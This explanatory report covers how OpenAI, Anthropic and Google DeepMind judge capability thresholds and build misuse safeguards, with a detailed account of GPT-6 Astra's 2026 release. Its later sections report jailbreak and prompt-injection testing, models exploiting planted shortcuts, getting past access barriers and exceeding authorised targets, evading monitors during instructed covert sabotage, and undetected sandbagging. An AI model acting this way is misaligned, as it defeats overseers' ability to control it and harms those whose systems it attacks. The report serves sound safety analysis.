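Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use the agent. It reassesses an older model after a major change, such as letting customers retrain it. If it is unclear whether a model needs assessment, the internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

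Staff run the automated tests and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group then has three options:

- It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the scores stayed below the indicative ones chosen beforehand.
- It can ask for deeper research before it makes a recommendation.

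Suppose the indicative score on a troubleshooting test is 50 per cent and a new model scores 58 (both invented). That score would lead the group to investigate, and it might ask biologists to question the model the way a confused novice would. They might find that the model copes well with vague descriptions, or that it does well only when the problem is worded like an exam question. The group then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards.

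OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The company's leadership appoints its members for renewable one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership decides whether to release a model and also chooses the people who advise it on the model's dangers, and members who want another term may be reluctant to object.

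The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI says the committee reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1, and The Decoder reported that it could delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. Under the framework, the committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision, but neither has to approve it beforehand, so they can correct a mistake only if they learn of it in time.

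OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. In its latest description of the process, from November 2026, OpenAI was a little less definite, writing that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI now makes more decisions before release, so the new wording might mean only that the group doesn't review all of the smaller ones.

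### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, which covers whether the company believes its models have crossed any thresholds. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

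The policy does not cover what happens if the two officials disagree. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. This officer can therefore help decide both what it takes for a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts and whether a particular model does so.

The board and the trust have more power when marginal risk is central to the decision. If Anthropic thought that AI posed a high risk across the industry but wanted to go ahead mainly because rivals' models were already just as dangerous, both bodies would have to approve the Risk Report. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival include a public acknowledgement but not board approval.

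Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. Under the February 2025 version of Google's framework, an alert led to a response plan, which internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council had to approve. Like OpenAI's indicative scores, an alert requires more work but does not establish that the model has reached the level.

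### Three findings that are easy to confuse

"Shown to have crossed" means the developer has good evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes. "Cannot be ruled out" means the evidence is too weak to show that the model cannot do it. "Treated as crossed, as a precaution" means the developer has decided to apply the safeguards for that level without claiming that the model has reached it.

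Developers often treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, but they don't have to. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it has done this even without direct evidence of a crossing. It adds that some tests can help rule out a crossing, but that passing them does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Suppose too that models above the threshold pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and that models below it pass 80 per cent of the time because the test is easier than the real task. Passing the test would raise the chance that the new model has crossed the threshold only to 34 per cent, while failing would lower it to 10 per cent.

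The more harm safeguards would prevent relative to their cost, the less certain a company needs to be that a model has crossed a threshold before adding them. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the expected harm the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* is their cost, including delay and lost use. If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm in the event of a crossing, the company should add them at any probability above 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give a minimum probability in their frameworks, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 5 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance.

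In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new requirement put the burden of proof on whoever claimed that the model was still below the threshold. The current policy calls for a strong argument about safety once a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good one.

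### The main determinations, 2025 to 2026

| Date | Model and area | Conclusion | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Alert threshold reached, but not the Critical Capability Level | Strong results on early-warning tests |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biology | Treated as crossed | Anthropic could no longer rule out significant help to people with basic training |
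| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High | No definitive evidence; precaution |
| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biology and related weapons | Alert threshold reached | Technical knowledge in some scenarios |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cyber | Not High | Very capable, but below the threshold |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Treated as High | No definitive evidence, but OpenAI could not rule it out |
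| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Below CB-2 | Few new ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, cyber | Critical not ruled out | Early internal tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, cyber | Meets Critical | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened products |

The February 2026 decision on GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily people mistake a precaution for a finding. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High. On the same day, Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would think that OpenAI's tests had shown that the model reached High.

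OpenAI took 25 days to reach a determination on Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it had concluded the night before, from a few days of results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability. It immediately tightened security around the model and paused work that did not meet the new requirements, but it had not classified Astra as Critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI still described its evidence as "preliminary".

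Then, on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. This was a stronger claim than it had made about GPT-5.3-Codex and ChatGPT agent. It was based partly on Astra's laboratory attacks on hardened products, whereas OpenAI had made the earlier decisions because it could not rule out that those models met a threshold.

"Cannot rule out" also had different consequences in the two cyber cases. It was enough for OpenAI to apply the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex at release, whereas for Astra it led to interim restrictions while testing continued. The difference is understandable, because a Critical finding can require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase alone what a company will do next.

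### Is precaution a substitute for measurement?

A developer that wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous loses time and money, and some legitimate users lose access. A developer that makes the opposite mistake may find out only after someone has used the model to cause severe harm. Good evidence also takes time to collect. The randomised laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, and developers had released several generations of newer models by the time its results appeared. If developers had waited for such trials before adding biology safeguards, they would have released all of those newer models without safeguards.

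The main objection to the "cannot rule out" standard is that it can hide a decision that nobody outside the company can check. Weak tests can hardly ever rule out a dangerous capability, so a company that applied the standard consistently would have to treat almost every strong model as having crossed the threshold. In practice, companies do not go that far, and they decide for themselves which models to treat this way.

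When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that the model was "very capable" in cybersecurity but did not reach the High threshold, and that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. It used nearly the same words about the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex. It then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The models may well have improved, but OpenAI had not said in advance which result would change its answer from "does not reach" to "cannot rule out".

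Precaution can also weaken the incentive to measure a model's capabilities. Once a company applies the High safeguards for biology, a costly laboratory study will probably not change what the company does next. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". This default is reasonable, but readers learn little from it about whether the model was more dangerous than the previous one.

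OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected when told to. This makes it even harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. The second option would lead to more precautionary decisions that a threshold has been crossed, because a low score would be only weak evidence that it hadn't.

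Fixed scores would still require judgement, because someone has to choose them, and several of the biology tests became too easy within about a year. Precaution therefore seems the better rule for deciding whether to add safeguards. The objection to relying on judgement is stronger when a developer concludes that a model has *not* crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, because an error then leaves people less protected. Developers could answer much of this objection by publishing, before they test a model, what results would allow them to rule out a crossing. OpenAI already uses indicative scores internally for part of this purpose.

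### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

If determinations depend on judgement, it matters who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

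OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The site had published Constantin's article the day before without asking for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

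Both accounts describe separate senior people in charge of biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

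Dividing the work by subject could assign each risk to the people who know it best, but it could also leave nobody responsible for comparing the evidence across subjects or noticing that the standard of proof is looser in one area than in another. The formal procedure did not depend on the team, since the framework gives the assessment to the Safety Advisory Group and the decision to leadership. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, so the reorganisation, whatever its extent, did not stop the company from reaching an inconvenient conclusion.

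## What must be in place before a High-capability model is released?

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and security controls that protect the model from theft, before it releases a model it treats as High. The safeguards work in layers. The model refuses some requests, other AI models check its conversations, staff ban users who keep making prohibited requests, and vetted users get more help than the public.

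OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent blocked detailed help with dangerous work for almost everyone. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex left most of the model's skills available and depended more on who the user was. OpenAI has published catch rates for several layers of the biology safeguards, but its framework does not specify how reliable the safeguards as a whole must be.

### The Safeguards Report

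OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways someone could use the planned release to cause severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a result it has to reach. They put the evidence into a Safeguards Report, along with any notable limitations of that evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk.

For misuse, OpenAI has to show that at least one of three claims covers every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of:

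- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and jailbreaks don't work.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

Suppose the danger is that the model helps a novice work out why an attempt to grow a known pathogen failed. To support the first claim, OpenAI might show that skilled testers rarely got a usable answer, even after many hours of trying. For the second, it might show that staff find such users within days, while the laboratory work takes months. For the third, it might offer this kind of help only to laboratories it has checked.

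The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. For example, it gave GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, the biology safeguards it had built for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. Reusing safeguards saves work, but safeguards that block the same share of harmful answers can leave more risk on a more capable model, because the answers that get through may be more useful to an attacker.

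### Trained refusals

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI and outside experts mapped the stages of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus and turning it into a weapon. They looked for critical steps, meaning those where failure would stop an attacker or cause a long delay and where AI could help a great deal. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company also decided to guard against experts seeking help with known agents, although its High threshold covers only novices.

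OpenAI then sorted biology content into three groups. The first, help with weapons, has hardly any legitimate use, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse it. The second is high-risk dual-use work, such as practical help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers may need this help, but OpenAI trained the model never to give it in usable detail. The third is general scientific explanation, which the model can provide.

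ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of difficult prompts written by biologists trying to get forbidden answers, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High. Training alone therefore failed on about one in eight of these prompts. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 96.9 per cent of borderline and high-risk prompts that resembled real use. Both sets leave out ordinary questions, so the failure rate across all conversations would be much lower.

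### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the three groups and determines whether the user may see it. The two models screen users' messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools, and its final answers.

| Layer | Test material | Share of relevant cases caught | Share of flags that were correct |
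|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A false alarm from the topic classifier does little harm because it only triggers a second check, but one from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate answer. In a test on hard cases, about 35 of every 100 that the monitor flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content. It built the test partly from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor probably catches a larger share of ordinary attempts than it did of the test cases.

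In real use, false alarms could make up a much larger share of the flags, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 84 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. These figures are invented except for the catch rate, which is approximate. The monitor would stop 84 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 92 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

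The layers work best if they fail on different requests. If the failures were independent, the two classifiers together would catch about 80 per cent (0.960 × 0.838) of the dangerous answers that got past the model's training. Training fails 12.1 per cent of the time, so about 2.4 per cent of the hardest requests would get through all three layers. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI tested each layer on different material and an attacker would look for a method that defeats all three at once.

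Classifiers are also central to the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic activated with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them using written rules about what to allow and block. It now promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version, but doesn't state in that promise how robust the first version was. The protections also include exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and research into how attackers operate. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will always be adequate, because attackers keep adapting.

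### Monitoring and banning accounts

OpenAI expects that someone using ChatGPT agent to make a biological weapon would have to question it persistently for weeks or months. Even if the layers of safeguards failed independently and together let through 2.4 per cent of attempts, a person who needed 20 forbidden answers would have to make about 850 requests on average, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice.

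Automated systems and biosecurity experts review conversations, and OpenAI bans people who try to create a biological threat. It also tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and it may inform the police in extreme cases. But a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many questions, would let an attacker get the same answers with far fewer requests.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI adds up the risk from each account over time, gives strikes, and sends serious cases to experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), serious cyber risk is better assessed from whole campaigns than from single actions. A request to scan a network reveals little, since the person may own the network, but a month of requests might show someone choosing victims and preparing to steal data.

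Banning a user protects the public only if it happens before the harm. Biological laboratory work is slow, so OpenAI may have time to act even after the model has given a dangerous answer. But a cyberattacker can use a working exploit the same day and still has it after being banned.

### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Sixteen people with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to break ChatGPT agent's safeguards before its release. VentureBeat reports that the model could combine published research on modifying and creating biological threats. AISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, also tested the safeguards.

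OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the outside testers found, but the review *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* points out that this left it unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. The fixes presumably made the product safer, but they made the test results out of date. To measure the improved safeguards, OpenAI would need testers to attack them again and record how much time and skill each success took.

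In a continuing collaboration on its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI much more access than an ordinary attacker has. AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal rules on biological misuse, and the monitors' written reasoning. It could also have individual layers switched off, which is useful because a strong outer layer can hide a weak inner one that would matter if someone later got past the outer layer.

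After release, OpenAI ran a bug bounty that asked selected researchers to complete a series of steps with one universal jailbreak. Staff check and fix the weaknesses that researchers report, as well as any that staff find on social media or in real conversations, and may retrain the model. OpenAI also lists the number of jailbreaks seen in past use as possible evidence that safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doubts that this number reveals much about whether a skilled, determined team could break into a new model. The doubt is reasonable, since a single team could be enough for a biological attack and would try to avoid detection.

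*Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praises OpenAI's precaution, detailed system card and outside testing as an example for other developers. It leaves open whether the safeguards can prevent misuse while allowing beneficial work. The published results don't resolve this question either, because they show how the safeguards performed against testers over a limited period, while a real attacker could keep trying for months.

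### Trusted access, and why cyber needs it more

With trusted access, a developer gives vetted users help that it withholds from others. OpenAI treats the same three kinds of request differently in its biology and cybersecurity packages.

| Kind of request | ChatGPT agent, biology | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations | Full help |
| High-risk dual use | Detailed help for vetted users only | Access by default for logged-in users; frequent users must verify their identity |
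| Weapons or harmful hacking | Refused, even for vetted users | Refused, and repeated requests can cost even verified users their access |

A narrow block is practical in biology because the few people who need detailed help with a dangerous virus usually work somewhere with biosafety rules that OpenAI can check. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI planned to consider an applicant's biosafety, security and intended use before giving access. A student can still ask how viruses reproduce or how vaccines work.

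A similar block in cybersecurity would cut off defenders, who need the same skills as attackers and often work alone or for small companies. OpenAI therefore treats advanced attacks on other people's systems as the main danger and tries to keep the same techniques available for defence.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on 5 February, the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Users who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced capabilities, and they were still monitored afterwards. OpenAI is a little unclear about what everyone else gets by default. It says that logged-in users have access to the advanced capabilities, but also that it trained the model to leave out the riskiest details.

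OpenAI later added more restricted access levels. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, describes an invitation-only programme that gave approved researchers a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. From 1 June 2026, individuals using the most capable cyber models had to turn on stronger account security, which supports physical security keys. This is sensible because a criminal who takes over a trusted account also gets its privileges. OpenAI made further changes for Astra.

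These safeguards delay legitimate users, deny them some answers and reduce their privacy. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system could send security work to the older GPT-5.2 if it wrongly flagged the request as suspicious. A tester might then get a worse answer in the middle of a job. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but security workers are a small part of all users, so that portion could still include many of their requests.

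Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can temporarily lose access to a High or Critical model while staff review their activity. OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate research and defensive work. Verification also favours people with established employers and accepted identity documents, so an independent researcher who wants to stay anonymous may have to use a weaker model. A patient criminal, however, might obtain false credentials.

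These burdens seem easier to justify for advanced attack work than for basic security questions. Letting people log in and work normally until they show a pattern of risky use reduces the burden on most of them, but OpenAI may give a new attacker some advanced help before monitoring detects the pattern.

### Security controls and copied capabilities

Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid all of these layers, so OpenAI's framework requires security controls while a High-capability model is still in development. Staff should have only the access they need for their jobs, use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and get approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also requires encryption, constant monitoring and regular outside audits.

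The version of a model that testers use can be the most attractive target for theft, because almost all of its refusals have been removed. OpenAI added security controls to protect the test version of ChatGPT agent.

For models that can help with known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft, for example by centrally controlling outside software and updates. For models that can help create new weapons, it recommends security against well-funded attackers, so readers have some idea of which thieves the controls should stop. OpenAI lists many sound practices, but the critic of its framework could not judge from them how secure the company is, and wanted OpenAI to publish results from attempted break-ins and name the kinds of attacker it expects to resist.

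Protecting the weights also doesn't stop people from copying a model's capabilities through its answers. In adversarial distillation, someone collects a model's outputs without permission and uses them to train another model, which may have no safeguards. The model's private reasoning is especially valuable for this training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran the test itself, however, and another model can still learn from the ordinary answers shown to users.

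Before employees widely use a High cyber model, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully. Under its framework, the company can rely on evidence of good behaviour, effective oversight, or a system that restricts what the model can do. The critic objects that a model might behave well in every test but occasionally act dangerously. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It now also monitors every internal use of frontier models with tools.

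OpenAI has since agreed to let outsiders examine some of these protections. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, one of the four organisations involved, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

### How much protection is sufficient?

The critic mainly objects that "sufficiently minimize" could apply to any dangerous capability, so it sets no particular standard for High models. Suppose testers need 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak in one model and 200 hours in another. Readers can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI could release both models, only the second, or neither.

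OpenAI said its April 2025 update introduced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The update added Safeguards Reports and a commitment to reassess safeguards when new evidence appears. These make it harder to overlook a weakness, but outsiders still can't tell from them how serious a weakness must be to stop a release. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which safeguards future models will need.

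In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The paper expresses hope that these documents will become safety cases, the detailed risk arguments used in other safety-critical industries. It also expresses doubt that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. The proposal concerns training, but the same difficulty applies to safeguards at release.

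The developers are right that a number chosen years ahead could be badly wrong for a new model or a new kind of attack. That risk is a weaker reason for leaving out the standard at release, when the company has already tested the safeguards and decided they are good enough. OpenAI's procedure includes choosing a required result for each safeguard. For ChatGPT agent, it published a minimum catch rate of 95 per cent for the topic classifier but no minimum for the reasoning monitor, for which it reported 83.8 per cent.

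OpenAI leaves some details out of its public summaries because attackers could use them. That is a good reason not to describe a jailbreak, but OpenAI would reveal much less by publishing targets, such as how many hours of expert effort the safeguards must withstand or how quickly staff must stop a dangerous user. If it published these targets before testing, outsiders could see when a model had missed one and ask why the company released it anyway.

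## How were the models with the strongest cyber skills released?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than four weeks after it first said that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The customer version blocks advanced work such as writing exploits, which OpenAI reserved for a small group of testers. Anthropic had been stricter in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, although its safety framework has no cyber threshold. In late September, OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor because of how that model behaved in tests.

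### From first warning to release

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it listed the controls it was adding. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. Staff had to pause any work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Whenever Astra worked as an agent, monitors read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and could call security staff to interrupt it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

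On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown, in which it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and went ahead, but many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together the safeguards for training and release.

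It is not clear how much of this slowdown the Critical threshold caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and describes the pause as the company's first over safety. But OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. The 7 August restrictions are a clearer case of the threshold changing what the company did.

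OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the version about to be released. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT users and software developers, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026).

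### What customers could and could not do

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI first let a group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted security users.

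For everyone else, OpenAI used the same kinds of safeguards as for its High models: trained refusals, classifiers, and later review of suspicious accounts. It strengthened them mainly by making Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and by monitoring those accounts across several conversations together. This monitoring helps against someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions and asks each one in a new chat.

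OpenAI warned that these measures would at first disrupt legitimate work more than it wanted. Its monitors might stop a long task unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through another company's software stops.

In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's system card, the company's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly on it. If the published percentages come from that set, as seems likely, Sol was at a disadvantage. OpenAI did try to make the test fair to attackers by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training.

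### What repeated attempts do to one layer

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that 8.5 per cent of the test requests were not refused. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.915ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one success, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
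| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would have a better than even chance of breaking Astra within eight attempts. Breaking Astra would take about 12 attempts on average, compared with two or three for Sol. But a layer that stops more than nine requests in ten gives little protection by itself against someone who can keep trying.

The calculation overstates the real risk, partly because attempts are not independent. In an extreme case, 85 prompts in 1,000 might always work and the other 915 never, so resending a failed prompt would achieve nothing. New prompts would help, but those that rely on the same trick tend to fail together. Most people also lack an attacker model like the one that wrote prompts for OpenAI's testers.

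According to the system card, the jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. If those safeguards stopped 80 per cent of the requests that Astra failed to refuse (a hypothetical figure), the chance of success would fall to 1.7 per cent per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall from 59 to 16 per cent. Repeated attempts may also get an account classed as higher risk, after which Astra refuses more requests. A working attack on a hardened system would also require much more than one forbidden answer.

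However, the test can understate the risk from a skilled attacker because its prompts are fixed. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and a jailbreak that works once may work on many later questions. To account for this, OpenAI ran a second test in which an automated attacker adapts its approach during the conversation. The model passes only if it withstands all *n* of the attacker's attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

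Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured another kind of repeated attack, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page. It estimated that with 15 attempts per scenario, at least one would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against Sol. (The match with the earlier 8.5 per cent is a coincidence.) These attacks hijack an honest user's agent, so the results don't measure how well Astra withstands a criminal customer. But attackers can try repeatedly, so a result for 15 attempts is much more realistic than a result for one.

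### Safeguards against Astra itself

At the Critical level, OpenAI also has to guard against the model attacking something nobody told it to attack. OpenAI relies first on training Astra to respect limits and second on monitoring that can stop it.

The test results on the first are mostly good. In one test, a second AI model blocked a command that Astra or Sol tried to run. Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another, OpenAI set very hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to exploit the shortcut in more than half the cases, while Astra left it alone.

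Astra looked for a way past ordinary barriers, such as a message denying it access to a file, in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but 19 per cent is a high rate for a model that can break into hardened systems. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra is reliable in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support that caution, since Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised targets in simulated cyberattacks.

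The second layer has become harder to rely on because much of the monitoring depends on a model's written reasoning, which Astra can control better than its predecessors could. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When their reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. A model that can control its reasoning in this way might also be able to leave out evidence of wrongdoing.

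OpenAI tested this more directly by telling Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems without being noticed. Astra often got past monitors that were given only its reasoning, but almost never got past a specialised monitor that was also given its actions and was set to flag anything suspicious. Against the monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses, however, it sometimes avoided setting off the top-priority alert that summons the security team.

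In these tests Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI had better results when it measured what the model does unprompted. OpenAI therefore decided it could release Astra. It wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to show a model is well aligned. That condition is sensible, but outsiders need to know the limit to tell when OpenAI has reached it.

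### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI did not update the framework in time. On 18 August, it still described the revision as future work. On 1 September, it judged Astra by the April 2025 definition of Critical, and neither that announcement nor its safety overview of 3 September mentions a new version. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so it broke no promise. But it lost the main benefit of updating early, which was to decide what safeguards Critical capability should require before it had a nearly finished model to sell.

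OpenAI specified the safeguards in a series of public documents instead.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What OpenAI specified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announcement that Astra might be Critical | Isolated tests, limited network and tool access, stronger encryption, monitoring of all agentic use |
| 18 August | Post on the pace of development | Stronger isolation of research systems; staff pause an activity if they can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes |
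| 1 September | Announcement that Astra was Critical | The two dangers to cover, misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and what safeguards must achieve against each |
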